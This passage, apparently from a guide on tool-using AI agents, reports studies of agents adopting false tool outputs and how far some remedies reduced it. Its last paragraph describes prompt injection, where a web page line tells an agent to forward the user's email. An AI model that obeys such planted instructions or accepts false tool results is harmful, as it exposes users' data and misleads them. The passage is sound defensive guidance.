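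The rate was much lower for the image-processing agents in *ToolGate*, where a wrong tool output turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). Language models labelled those cases, and two rounds of labelling often disagreed.

No remedy worked well in Yang and colleagues' tests. Telling six models to check conflicting results with further calls lowered adoption of false results from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools returned correct results. The search test was hard for this remedy because the researchers had planted the same false answer for each question in advance. Telling models to compare results with their own knowledge lowered adoption in search further, to 67.6%, but it also lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Labelling a search result as unreliable lowered adoption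 to 70.3%. Training on examples of resisting false results didn't help consistently. For an important value, an independent source or a check in ordinary code is safer than relying on the model to notice the error.

Returned text can also contain instructions, such as a line on a web page that tells the agent to forward the user's email. The harness should present tool output as data and never treat it as permission to act. Some developers train models to give instructions in tool output lower priority than those from the system or the user, but a model may still follow them, so the harness should require the user's approval for sensitive actions.
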